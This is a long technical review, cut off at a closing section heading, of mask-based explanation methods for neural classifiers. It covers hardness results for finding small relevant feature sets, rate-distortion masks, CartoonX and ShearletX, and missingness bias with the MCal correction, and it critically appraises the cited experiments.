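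Suppose the formula is true when u is on and v and w are off. Keeping the five copies of u guarantees that u is on. The copies of v take random values, and v is on only if all five are on, which has probability 1/32. The same holds for w. The formula is true with probability at least (31/32)², or about 94%, so five features are enough. Any formula that can be made true needs at most 15 features.

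If the formula can never be true, only the extra switches can produce a "yes". Setting even one of them at random lowers the probability of a "yes" to 50%, so the smallest relevant set contains all 1,001.

An algorithm that always came within a factor of 60 of the smallest set would return at most 900 features if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1,001 if it is not, so its output would show whether the formula can be true. Adding more switches makes the gap larger, and the full proof adds enough to rule out every factor of the form d^(1−α).

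### What the theorems imply for real networks

The classifier in this proof is artificial, built to encode a logic puzzle. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that their analysis is worst-case, and that people routinely solve many optimisation problems that are NP-hard in general. A network trained on photographs may be much easier to explain. The theorems don't show how often hard cases occur, and nobody has shown that ordinary image classifiers are among them.

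*Explaining Neural Network Decisions Is Hard* (2020), a later workshop paper, extends the result to approximating R(e) at a single value of e. The theorem excludes only fast algorithms that work for every network and input, so the paper goes too far in concluding that no algorithm will provably find small relevant sets even where they exist. For a picture divided into a 4 × 4 grid, for example, we can test all 65,536 sets. With 220 fills for each set, this takes about 14 million runs, or ten hours at 400 runs a second.

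For finer masks, the theorems justify treating a search result only as an upper bound on R(e). If a search finds a region covering 5% of the picture and random fills confirm that its distortion is low enough, then R(e) is at most 5% for that fill. A small sufficient region is therefore good evidence about the network, but a large one may only mean that the search was poor.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that, for neural networks, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded approximation to the smallest set for one input unless P = NP. This holds even if the fill comes from a single sample. Checking a set takes just one run in that case, so the hardness comes entirely from the search. The result also applies to methods with a fixed fill, such as the one Kelly and colleagues use.

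Finding a set from which nothing more can be removed is also NP-hard in this setting. Starting with all the features and removing them one at a time while the rest remain sufficient can stop too early. Suppose a network recognises a face if both eyes are visible or both are replaced, but not if only one is replaced. The procedure then keeps both eyes because it can't remove either one alone, even though removing both would be harmless.

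This happens because keeping more of an input can make the prediction less stable. For example, suppose a classifier answers "bird" unless the picture contains a cat and no bird's head, and the original picture contains both. If separate coin tosses decide whether the head and the cat are present, the answer is "bird" three times out of four. If we keep the cat and randomize only the head, the probability of "bird" falls to one half.

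Bassan and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if we use one fixed set of features for all inputs and average its success over them. In the cat example, keeping the cat feature raises the average probability of preserving the answer from 0.625 to 0.75, although it lowers the probability for the picture with both. Removing features one at a time then always ends in a set from which nothing more can be removed, and takes polynomial time for a fixed sample of inputs. If the features are also independent, a similar procedure finds a set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest possible.

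Such a set serves a different purpose from a heatmap. A bank could use it to learn which of an applicant's details its model generally needs. For photographs, the set would be a fixed group of pixel positions, which is of little use when a bird is on the left in one picture and on the right in the next.

### Passing averages through the layers

Macdonald and colleagues use a heuristic called RDE, for Rate-Distortion Explanation. RDE needs the mean and variance of the score over all random fills, and estimates them in one pass instead of running the network on many samples. The fill is Gaussian, with a mean and variance estimated from the training images. If a pixel has value x and its fill has mean μ and variance σ², a mask value m gives the pixel a mean of m·x + (1 − m)·μ and a variance of (1 − m)²·σ².

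A layer first computes weighted sums of its inputs. The mean of each sum is the weighted sum of the input means. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the variance of the sum is the sum of the input variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight. If the inputs are Gaussian, the sum is too, so this step adds no error.

The layer then sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU. For a Gaussian input with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let η = μ/σ, let g(η) be the height of the standard bell curve at η, and let G(η) be the area to its left. The new mean and variance are

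mean = σ·g(η) + μ·G(η),

variance = μσ·g(η) + (σ² + μ²)·G(η) − mean².

For μ = 0 and σ = 1, the mean is 0.40 and the variance 0.34. These values are exact, but the result is no longer Gaussian, because it is exactly zero half the time. The method, called assumed density filtering, treats the result as a Gaussian with the same mean and variance and passes it to the next layer. The error may be small where the next layer adds up many of these values, since sums of many roughly independent quantities are close to Gaussian. But units that share inputs are not independent, and errors can build up over many layers.

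Tracking all the correlations would be impractical. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a table of the covariance between every pair has nearly 23 billion entries. The simpler version of RDE ignores correlations. The other version approximates the table with 30 patterns of variation, which take about 4.5 million numbers to store, and passes those patterns through the layers.

The search itself works like the other mask searches:

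1. Set every mask value to 0.2.
2. Compute the mean and variance of each masked pixel and pass them through the network.
3. Calculate D(m) from the mean and variance of the score, and add λ times the sum of the mask.
4. Move the mask values a little in the direction that lowers this total, keeping them between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the mask stops improving.

The objective has no smoothness penalty, and every colour value has its own mask value. A faint pattern that worked with only one fill would be unlikely to help, because the objective averages over all fills. The averaging doesn't rule out patterns that work with nearly every fill.

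Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues replace the Gaussian calculation with an average over sampled fills. This works for any differentiable model and for non-Gaussian fills, including generated ones, but each step needs several runs of the network.

### Tests on digits and photographs

Macdonald and colleagues tested RDE on 50 images from each of two datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 × 28 grey pixels, and their network for it has an accuracy of 99%. STL-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes. For these they retrained VGG16 and replaced its max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of several neighbouring values, with layers that pass on the average. The modified network has an accuracy of 93.5%. They may have made the change because averaging is a weighted sum and therefore fits the formulas for means and variances.

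The score is the logit of the top class. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues point out a drawback of measuring distortion in logits. If a fill raises the logits of all classes by 3, the probabilities stay the same, but the distortion is ½ × 3² = 4.5.

The test resembles an insertion curve. It starts with a completely random image, restores the original values in order of claimed importance, and records the distortion as it goes. The distortion is averaged over 512 random fills for each digit and 64 for each photograph. A good ordering makes it fall quickly. The plot approximates the rate-distortion function from above, since no ordering can do better than the best set of each size.

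Macdonald and colleagues compared RDE with seven other methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients. On MNIST, RDE's distortion fell fastest. On STL-10, it fell fastest while only a few values had been restored, but other methods had lower distortion at higher rates. The researchers expected this, because RDE's sparse masks mark only the most relevant features. After restoring those features, the test adds the many values tied at zero in random order.

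The test measures nearly what RDE minimises, the distortion under random fills for a given amount kept, and none of the seven competitors has that objective. The result is still evidence that the heuristic works reasonably well. RDE relies on the Gaussian approximation, while the test runs the network on sampled fills, so the masks would not have done so well if the approximation were very poor. But the test cannot show that low distortion is a better criterion than those behind the other methods.

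The comparison also leaves out Fong and Vedaldi's masks, the method closest to RDE, so we can't tell how much of RDE's lead comes from averaging over random fills and how much from searching for a mask. The results involved little tuning, since Macdonald and colleagues chose λ using only one image from each dataset.

For a handwritten six, both versions of RDE highlight an area at the top of the digit that distinguishes it from a zero or an eight. A six is recognizable partly because no stroke closes its upper loop. Random fill can reveal that this absence matters because it sometimes puts a bright pixel there, which a black fill never does.

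### Fixing the rate in advance

Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta remove λ by fixing the rate. They minimise D(m) while keeping the sum of the mask values to at most k, much as extremal perturbations fix the area. They use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which at each step finds the k features whose mask values would lower the distortion fastest if raised, then moves the mask part of the way towards keeping only those features.

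On photographs, the original RDE masks were about as sparse as the new ones with k fixed at 2,000, which is 1.3% of the 150,528 colour values. RDE had in effect optimised the curve near that rate, which helps to explain the earlier result that its lead ended at higher rates. On MNIST, its masks were most similar to those with k = 100, or 13% of the pixels.

On the digits, masks made for one value of k had low distortion at that rate but did less well at other rates. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta therefore averaged the masks for many values of k, so that features selected at many rates rank highest. On STL-10, this average had lower distortion than the original RDE at every rate. The larger masks mostly added features to the smaller ones, so the order was fairly consistent. This isn't guaranteed in general, because the best set of two features may not contain the best single feature. In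 that case, no single ordering is best at every rate.

They also optimised the order directly, by minimising the average distortion over all rates. This average is the area under the test curve, so they expected the method to come first on MNIST, and it did. They did not try it on the photographs, because representing an order of 150,528 values takes a table with nearly 23 billion entries.

### Sets that are sufficient for every fill

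A δ-relevant set allows some fills to change the answer. Researchers in neural network verification, who use mathematical proofs to establish how a network behaves, ask for a stricter kind of set. A provably sufficient set preserves the prediction for every permitted change to the other features. In the toy classifier, {a, c} is provably sufficient but {c} is not, because one fill in four leaves both wings blank.

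Removing features one at a time works better here. If a set is sufficient however the other features are filled in, adding features to it keeps it sufficient, so the problem with the two eyes does not arise. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls a sufficient set minimal if removing any single feature would make it insufficient. Finding a minimal set takes a separate proof attempt for each feature.

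Such a set need not be the smallest. If a network recognises a bird from its head alone or from its two wings together, the pair of wings is minimal in this sense, although the head is a smaller set. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that most methods for neural networks are designed to find sets that are minimal in this weaker sense, because finding the smallest set is again intractable in general.

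The smallest set is much easier to find if the network cannot combine features. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results. One can then calculate the worst effect of each hidden feature separately, and the number of proof attempts grows only in proportion to the number of features. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses such a model to illustrate that a minimal set need not be the smallest. Additive models suit tables of data better than photographs, where a single pixel conveys almost nothing without its neighbours.

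For ordinary image networks, the main obstacle is the time each proof takes. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) describe how the usual procedure keeps a feature when the proof attempt runs out of time, since nobody has shown that the feature is safe to remove. On a network with about 230,000 ReLU units, the set of kept features for one MNIST digit covers so much of the image that it explains very little.

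They solve this by sorting the pixels into three groups. Invariant pixels can all change together without affecting the prediction. Pixels are counterfactual if the program found a change that alters the prediction, and unknown if it ran out of time. Later proof attempts let the unknown pixels vary too, which makes it easier to find a change that alters the prediction. For the same digit, the counterfactual pixels cover only a small part of the image and point to a recognisable change into another digit. Earlier methods struggled beyond networks with tens of ReLU units. This one finds counterfactual pixels in networks with hundreds of thousands, although the large networks in these experiments were specially trained to be easier to verify.

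The guarantee is also limited to changes much smaller than hiding a pixel. In the MNIST example, each pixel may change by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A white stroke outside the sufficient set therefore stays at 0.75 or brighter in every image the proof covers, and the network can still use it. The prediction provably survives any such change, but the same set might have a high distortion if random values replaced the other pixels completely.

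## Masking edges and textures instead of pixels: CartoonX and ShearletX

A smooth pixel mask keeps or hides whole regions. In a photograph of a child playing a harp, a smooth mask that keeps the harp also keeps much of the child, so we can't tell whether the network needs the child. A mask that doesn't have to be smooth can create shapes that weren't in the image. In the paper that introduces ShearletX, Kolek and colleagues show such a mask producing a barn outline that isn't in the original photograph of a barn.

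CartoonX and ShearletX avoid this choice by masking edges, textures and areas of slowly changing brightness instead of pixels. A mask can then keep an edge while removing the texture in the same place.

### Wavelets and shearlets

A wavelet transform rewrites an image as a list of numbers, called coefficients. Most of them measure how strongly the brightness changes at one place, at one scale and in one direction. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, needs only averages and differences. Take a row of four pixels with values 6, 6, 6 and 2:

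1. Average each pair, which gives 6 and 4.
2. Take half the difference within each pair, which gives 0 and 2. These are the fine details.
3. Do the same with the two averages, which gives an overall average of 5 and a coarse detail of 1.

The row is now 5, 1, 0, 2. We can recover the pixels exactly, because 5 ± 1 gives 6 and 4, then 6 ± 0 gives 6 and 6, and 4 ± 2 gives 6 and 2.

For an image, the transform works along both rows and columns, and separates horizontal, vertical and diagonal details. After five rounds, a 256 × 256 image becomes 64 coarse averages and 65,472 details, as many values as there were pixels. Sharp edges need many fine coefficients, but in smooth areas these are close to zero, so a few coarse coefficients can describe a large plain surface.

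Wavelets are inefficient for long edges because each one covers a roughly square patch. A shearlet covers a narrow strip, which can lie at many angles. If the strip's width is a fraction a of the picture, its length is about √a. At a = 1/64, the strip is 1/8 of the picture long, so eight strips can follow an edge across the whole picture, whereas squares of the same width would take 64. *On the sample complexity of Fourier compressed sensing* (2026) also notes that images with such edges need considerably fewer shearlet than wavelet coefficients. But the program has to compute many more coefficients to find the few that matter. The shearlet transform in ShearletX produces 49 for every pixel and colour channel.

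### CartoonX

Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, apply the rate-distortion objective to wavelet coefficients. Let h be the image's coefficients, W⁻¹ the inverse transform and v random noise. The score f is the probability of the predicted class, and CartoonX solves

min_m λ·Σ_i m_i + E_v[ (f(x) − f(W⁻¹(m·h + (1 − m)·v)))² ].

The procedure is:

1. Transform the image and set every mask value to 1. The three colour channels share one mask.
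2. Draw 64 sets of Gaussian noise. At each scale, the noise has the same mean and variance as the image's own coefficients.
3. Mix the coefficients with each set of noise according to the mask, turn the mixtures back into pictures and run the network on them.
4. Compute the average squared change in the score, add the penalty on the mask, and adjust the mask to lower the total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 2,000 steps.
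6. Multiply the final mask by the coefficients of a greyscale copy of the image and invert the result.

Kolek and colleagues chose noise over generated content because a generator might redraw the evidence. Filling with zeros gave much less meaningful results.

#### How to read the output

A bright pixel in the output isn't necessarily important, because the output is a simplified picture rather than a heatmap. Sharp detail is the most informative part, because the penalty discourages keeping the many fine coefficients it requires. Where detail has blurred, the network could do without it. The blur itself may not matter either, since a few coarse coefficients can cover a large area while adding almost nothing to the penalty. Kolek and colleagues point out in their general account of the framework that a black area is ambiguous, since either the mask removed it or it was already black in the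 photograph.

In a photograph classified as "sports car", CartoonX blurs out another car and some dogs. In one classified as "basketball", it blurs the crowd but keeps the player and the basket. Its images also offer clues to some misclassifications. MobileNetV3-Small, a compact image network, classified a man holding a dog as "diaper", and the CartoonX image looks like a man holding a baby. Kolek and colleagues suggest that the network associates this pose with babies, and babies with diapers.

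The CartoonX and ShearletX papers describe the output as an image that is enough to retain the classification, but the search never runs the network on that image. During the search, the network receives colour pictures with noise in place of the hidden coefficients, while the published picture is grey and has no noise. Running the network on the published picture would be a simple check, especially useful when the explanation depends on what the picture looks like to a person.

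#### The test on 100 photographs

Kolek and colleagues ranked the coefficients of 100 ImageNet photographs by importance, kept the highest-ranked ones and randomised the rest. CartoonX had lower distortion than the pixel-based methods when few coefficients were kept. But a small share of well-chosen wavelet coefficients describes a photograph much better than the same share of pixels, which is why wavelets are useful for image compression. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the wavelets rather than from finding what the network uses.

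The paper notes that keeping random wavelet coefficients is no more efficient than keeping random pixels. A stricter baseline would keep the largest wavelet coefficients, as a compression program does, without using the network.

### ShearletX and its spatial penalty

Kolek and colleagues later criticised CartoonX for leaving blurry areas that are hard to interpret. They also noted that the original paper had not compared it with smooth pixel masks. With S as the shearlet transform, the ShearletX objective is

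max_m E_v[ f(S⁻¹(m·S(x) + (1 − m)·v)) ] − λ₁·‖m‖₁ − λ₂·‖S⁻¹(m·S(x))‖₁.

The first term rewards a high class probability after masking, as in the preservation game. The second limits how many coefficients the mask keeps. The third, the spatial penalty, adds up the absolute pixel values of the remaining picture.

The wavelet version shows why this penalty helps. After five rounds of the Haar transform, the coarsest coefficients each affect 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels and the finest affect only four. CartoonX penalizes both equally, so removing a large blur barely lowers its penalty. The spatial penalty applies to every pixel that the blur brightens.

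Smooth areas can still survive if the classifier relies on them. For example, ShearletX keeps the brown of an English foxhound's head and the green of a frog, but it may distort colours that don't matter to the classification. Since black pixels add nothing to the spatial penalty, keeping dark areas still adds less to it than keeping bright ones.

WaveletX is ShearletX with wavelets in place of shearlets. In the published examples, it removes most of CartoonX's blur, so part of the improvement comes from the penalty rather than the shearlets. ShearletX draws crisper edges but is slower. It took 54 seconds to explain one decision of MobileNetV3-Small, compared with 8 for WaveletX and 12 for a smooth pixel mask of fixed area.

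### The theorem that masking creates no new edges

Kolek and colleagues regard mask artefacts as artificial edges, and prove that masking shearlet coefficients cannot create any in a continuous image. Such an image has a brightness at every point, not just on a grid of pixels. They represent its edges by the wavefront set WF(x), which lists every place and direction in which the image isn't smooth. If x̂ is the image after masking, the theorem states that

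WF(x̂) ⊂ WF(x).

The proof uses the known fact that, as the strips get thinner, shearlet coefficients at a place and direction without an edge shrink towards zero faster than any power of the width a. Masking multiplies each coefficient by a number between 0 and 1, so the masked coefficients shrink at least as fast, and a smooth place stays smooth.

The printed proof assumes that the masked coefficients are exactly the shearlet coefficients of the image rebuilt from them. This is generally false, because shearlets overlap. Most lists of numbers aren't the shearlet coefficients of any image, so rebuilding an image from such a list and transforming it again gives different numbers. The theorem may well still be true, since each shearlet overlaps strongly only with similar ones, but the proof needs an extra step to show this.

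A similar theorem for WaveletX avoids that problem because its wavelets don't overlap in this sense. However, the theorem as formally stated also covers Haar wavelets, and it is false for them. Haar wavelets are made of steps, so removing one from a smooth ramp of brightness leaves a jump. Similarly, in the row of four pixels, hiding the fine detail of 2 turns 6, 6, 6, 2 into 6, 6, 4, 4, which has a new step in the middle. The CartoonX paper used a smoother wavelet by default and found that Haar wavelets produced pictures built from large squares.

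The theorem also doesn't fully apply to digital images, because it describes what happens as the strips become infinitely thin, and a digital image has no detail finer than a pixel. Masking can therefore still produce changes that look like edges, and how often this happens can only be determined by experiment.

A mask that creates no new edges can still produce a misleading picture, because it can select parts of existing edges and change their contrast. MobileNetV3-Small classified a photograph of clothes hangers as a crab, and ShearletX produced an image that resembles one. Kolek and colleagues interpret this image as showing the crab that the classifier detected, but the search may have assembled a crab from lines that had little to do with the misclassification. Running the same search for a class that the network did not predict, such as lobster, would help to distinguish these explanations.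 If the search also produced a convincing lobster, the crab image would be weak evidence of what caused the misclassification.

### Two new scores

The hallucination score measures artificial edges in digital images. A program marks the edge pixels in the original image and in the explanation, and the score is

HS = (number of edge pixels in the explanation but not in the image) / (number of edge pixels in the image).

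A score of 0.2 means the new edges amount to 20% of the original ones. Kolek and colleagues report that very few artificial edges are visible at a score of about 0.01.

The conciseness-preciseness score rewards explanations that preserve the prediction using little of the image:

CP = (share of the class probability retained) / (share of the image's information retained).

They measure information in three ways. The first adds up the absolute pixel values, and the second adds up the absolute coefficients in the method's own representation. The third uses entropy to estimate how many coefficients carry most of the image's energy. This estimate is 4 when four coefficients share all the energy equally, and 1 when a single coefficient carries all of it.

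The ratio can give very different explanations the same score. A mask that retains 90% of the probability with 10% of the information scores 9, and so does one that retains 45% with 5%. The second explanation is simpler, but it preserves less than half of the probability it is supposed to explain.

#### Results on 500 photographs

Kolek and colleagues compared four kinds of mask on 500 random photographs from the ImageNet validation set, using the ResNet18 network. The smooth masks covered 20% of the picture. The paper shows the results as scatter plots:

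| Mask | Artificial edges | Conciseness-preciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth pixel mask | almost none | below ShearletX on all three measures |
| Unrestricted pixel mask | very many | highest of all on the entropy measure |
| WaveletX | few | below ShearletX on all three measures |
| ShearletX | few, slightly fewer than WaveletX | above the smooth mask and WaveletX on all three |

The results were similar for smooth masks of 5% and 10%, and for MobileNetV3-Small. The hallucination scores are good evidence that masking edges and textures avoids most of the false patterns that unrestricted pixel masks create. They don't show an advantage over smooth masks, which had even fewer artificial edges.

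The evidence that ShearletX gives better explanations than smooth masks is weaker, because the same researchers designed the method and both scores. When information is measured by pixel values, the conciseness-preciseness score divides the retained probability by nearly the same quantity that the spatial penalty minimises, so the ShearletX search comes close to optimising the score directly. A smooth mask that must keep 20% of the picture retains roughly 20% of the total brightness, which limits its score to about 5 unless masking raises the probability. The edge detector is also based on shearlets. Kolek and colleagues chose it because it found edges more reliably than a standard detector, but it would be useful to repeat the test with a different detector.

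They also ran insertion and deletion tests on 50 photographs, comparing ShearletX with three gradient-based methods. When they restored shearlet coefficients in order of importance, the class probability at first rose faster than with the other methods. It later collapsed, probably because most coefficients were tied at zero, as in RDE's masks. Ranking pixels by their brightness in the ShearletX picture gave the best insertion curves on two of three networks. This ranking was competitive on deletion but not the best.

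### Sound and radio signals

The rate-distortion method can use any representation that a program can turn back into a valid input. *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities* applied the method to a network that identifies instruments from single notes. A Fourier transform splits each note into frequencies, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position in the cycle). For one guitar note, the mask kept frequencies between 30 and 60 hertz, where only the guitar samples have a characteristic slope.

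The paper then asked whether the network relies more on magnitude or on phase. It gave each of the two a single mask value for a whole class of instruments and filled whatever was hidden using a generator. The values below are the learned probabilities of keeping each part:

| Instrument | Magnitude | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Guitar | 0.0 | 0.999 |
| Keyboard | 0.003 | 1.0 |
| Bass | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| String | 1.0 | 0.0 |
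| Mallet | 0.005 | 0.217 |

For eight of the ten instruments, the search almost always kept the phase. This is surprising for the guitar, since the explanation of the single note highlighted a slope in the magnitude. The generator may have reconstructed a plausible magnitude from the phase. The low values for the mallet are also hard to interpret. They mean the penalty for keeping either part outweighed the change in the logit, so a smaller penalty might have given a different result.

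A second experiment, on radio reception in cities, is easier to interpret. The network receives a map with some buildings missing, along with the positions of the transmitters and a few measurements of signal strength, and predicts the strength everywhere else. In one city, it correctly predicted a radio shadow behind a building that was missing from its map. The search found that measurements of weak signal within the shadow influenced this prediction most. The signal there would have been stronger without an obstacle, so the network had probably inferred that a building was there.

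Other researchers have since masked the frequencies of time series. *FreqRISE* (2024) uses random masks, as RISE does for images, so it needs no gradients. *FLEXtime* (2024) learns a mask over bands of frequencies, because masking single Fourier frequencies can remove only patterns that line up with those frequencies.

### Later work on wavelets and pixel masks

In *RW-Net*, Zhang and Huang (2025) use a mask based on CartoonX to train a classifier of three-dimensional objects from few examples. The mask removes parts of the input that an earlier copy of the classifier doesn't need. They report better accuracy than earlier methods, but they also added wavelets to the network, so the improvement may not be due to the mask. Better accuracy also doesn't show that the masks explain the classifier's decisions correctly.

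*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence about the choice of representation than the comparison between ShearletX and smooth pixel masks, because it changes the representation while keeping the basic method the same. Its method calculates gradients for wavelet coefficients instead of searching for a mask. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, integrated gradients had an insertion area of 0.447 and a deletion area of 0.049 with wavelets. With pixels, both areas were 0.113.

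In one check on images, Kasmi and colleagues got the same insertion and deletion areas, to eight decimal places, from three different wavelets. They take this as a sign that the explanations don't depend on the wavelet. But different wavelets divide a picture differently, so such close agreement is unexpected and could mean that the wavelet setting had no effect in the test. Their main benchmark includes only gradient-based methods, so it doesn't test CartoonX or ShearletX.

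Summing a wavelet map's values at each scale also gives that scale's importance, which a pixel heatmap can't show. An ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than versions trained to resist adversarial changes, in line with earlier research. Kasmi and colleagues caution that even networks with random weights favour coarse scales, so a high value for coarse scales isn't enough to show what a network has learned.

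Trędowicz and colleagues address the original problem while still masking pixels, with a separate mask value for each one. Instead of requiring the mask to be smooth, they randomly crop, rotate, flip and recolour the masked picture during the search, so a pattern has to work under all these changes. Their review of earlier mask methods discusses neither CartoonX nor ShearletX. Applying the hallucination score to their masks would show whether these random changes prevent artificial edges as effectively as masking shearlets does.

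## When the drop comes from the mask and not from the missing feature

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly classifies as "tumor". When they blacked out patches away from the tumour and left the tumour visible, the model's answer changed to "healthy". An occlusion heatmap of this scan could mark the hidden patches as evidence for a tumour, when the black squares themselves may have caused the drop in the tumour score.

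One scan isn't enough to show that the mask itself changed the answer, because the network might really use the tissue around a tumour. The stronger evidence comes from the whole dataset, where masking pushed the answers towards "healthy" even when Sridhar and colleagues avoided masking the central patches, where most tumours lie. This kind of systematic shift is called missingness bias, and it happens because masked inputs differ from the training data.

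### Measuring the bias

The usual measure compares how often the model predicts each class before and after masking. Let q_c be the share of clean images that the model assigns to class c, and p_c the share of images it assigns to c after random masking. The bias is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of shares:

bias = Σ_c p_c · ln(p_c / q_c).

Suppose a classifier labels 50 of 100 scans "tumor" before masking and only 20 after. The bias is 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) = −0.183 + 0.376 = 0.193. If masking leaves the split at 50/50, the bias is 0.

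The measure can miss errors because it uses only the totals. If masking turned 30 "tumor" answers into "healthy" and 30 "healthy" answers into "tumor", 60 of the 100 answers would change, but the bias would still be 0.

It can also count a reasonable change as bias. Random masks sometimes cover the tumour, and a radiologist who saw only the remaining patches might also say "healthy". If everything were hidden, even an ideal classifier could only name the most common class every time. With two equally common classes, this gives a bias of ln 2, or 0.69.

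### Crossword puzzles and dropped patches

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied the problem by removing patches of 16 × 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. For ResNet-50, they painted the patches black.

With half of each picture hidden at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified one masked photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a label that fits the scattered black squares reasonably well. With only a quarter of the picture hidden, its new predictions were already mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones. Hiding the least relevant patches first also changed its predictions quickly.

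Filling patches with the average colour, random colours or random pixels gave similar results to filling them with black. Blur reduced the bias but did not remove it. Blur also hides less, since a person could still roughly recognise many of the fully blurred photographs. The bias was smaller for very large patches.

RISE and Shapley values are more prone to drops caused by the mask itself than occlusion with a single sliding square, because they hide much more of the picture at once. If every mask shifted the score by the same amount, that would only add a constant to a RISE map and leave its pattern unchanged. The pattern becomes misleading when some arrangements of hidden cells disturb the network more than others.

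A vision transformer lets researchers remove parts of an image without filling the gaps. The model cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues left out the tokens of the hidden patches and passed on the rest with their positions unchanged.

With the tokens dropped, ViT-S kept most of its original predictions even when large parts of the image were missing. When a prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one, as when flatworm became sea slug. Part of the improvement comes from the transformer itself, since ViT-S was also much less biased than ResNet-50 when patches were blacked out, though dropping the tokens reduced the bias further.

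Dropping tokens removes whole patches, so it can't isolate a detail smaller than 16 pixels. A token is also either present or absent, and gradient-based mask searches need values in between, so Jain and colleagues could not use dropped tokens with Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 method.

To see how the bias affects explanations, they ran LIME, another random-masking method, with eight different fill colours and compared the highest-ranked patches. For ResNet-50, the top patches from two colours overlapped little more than those from two random rankings would, so much of what the heatmap showed was an effect of the fill colour.

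### MCal: correcting the outputs

Generated fills try to make the masked picture look normal. Another option is to leave the picture as it is and correct the network's answer. Sridhar and colleagues do this with MCal, which adds one small step after the network:

1. Run the network on a clean image and record the class it predicts.
2. Hide random parts of the image, run the network again and record the logits z, one per class.
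3. Compute corrected logits Wz + b, where W is a square table of weights and b is a list of constants.
4. Adjust W and b so that the corrected logits predict the class recorded in step 1, and repeat over many images.

The network's own weights never change. With four classes, W and b contain only 20 numbers, and fitting takes a few seconds. The fitting objective is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking level, because the size of the bias depends on how much of the input is hidden.

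With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, W and b have about a million entries and could overfit a small sample. The paper suggests using only the diagonal of W in such cases. Its own tests are on medical data with few classes:

| Data | Uncorrected | Retrained on masked inputs | Built-in handling of missing parts | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.00067 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
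| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.00094 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (patient records) | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer (table of measurements) | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal has the lowest bias on seven of the eight datasets. The exception is the brain scans, the source of the opening example, where retraining left a bias of 0.00067, eleven times smaller than MCal's 0.0074. Both biases are low. For two equally common classes, MCal's corresponds to a shift from 50:50 to about 44:56, and retraining's to a shift to about 48:52.

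MCal also had an advantage in the comparison with retraining, because it used a different correction for every masking level while a single retrained model had to handle them all. In the appendix, MCal with one correction for all levels typically does worse than retraining. The table is therefore good evidence that a correction that takes little compute removes most of the shift in class frequencies, but not that it is generally better than retraining.

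The fourth column seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues. For the images, it gives results for a transformer that ignores the hidden patches, much as if they had been dropped. On the brain scans, this left slightly more bias than black patches did. The conflict may come from the difference in data. Half of a photograph of a dog usually still shows some of the dog, but half of a brain scan may show no tumour, and then "healthy" is a fair answer.

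If that is right, MCal sometimes corrects an answer that was not wrong. Its target is "tumor" whenever the clean scan gave "tumor", even if the mask covers the tumour completely. It receives only the logits, so it cannot distinguish a visible tumour among confusing black squares from a hidden one if both scans produce the same logits. Adding a constant to the "tumor" logit can make the totals right while individual answers are still wrong. However, Sridhar and colleagues report that accuracy on masked inputs stayed level or improved, which suggests that the correction recovers some real information.

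They also report better heatmaps. On the brain scans, the patches that LIME and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) ranked highest came closer to preserving the original confidence after the correction, when everything else was hidden. But MCal trains the model to keep its answer under masking, so we would expect this improvement for any choice of patches. Testing the corrected model on randomly chosen patches would show how much of the gain comes from the ranking.

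### A heatmap of the corrected model

A heatmap made with MCal describes the network and the correction together. This is appropriate if a hospital uses the corrected model, but the heatmap could be misleading if the hospital keeps using the original, even though the network's weights are the same in both.

A two-class model's score might be the "tumor" logit minus the "healthy" logit. Hiding patch A lowers the "tumor" logit by 2, and hiding patch B raises the "healthy" logit by 1, so A matters more. If the correction triples the weight of the "healthy" logit, the drops become 2 for A and 3 for B, and the order reverses. A correction that only added constants would change both drops equally and keep the order.

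The fitting procedure does not prevent such a reversal. A simple check would be to draw the heatmap with and without the correction and examine any patch whose rank changes a lot. Sridhar and colleagues published such a comparison for GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, on a medical exam question. After the correction, the word "hematuria" (blood in the urine) gained importance and "suprapubic" lost some. They note that blood in the urine is a hallmark of the drug reaction in the question, but that domain experts would have to validate the result. A medically sensible heatmap would not prove that the original model used the word.

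### Confidence under masking

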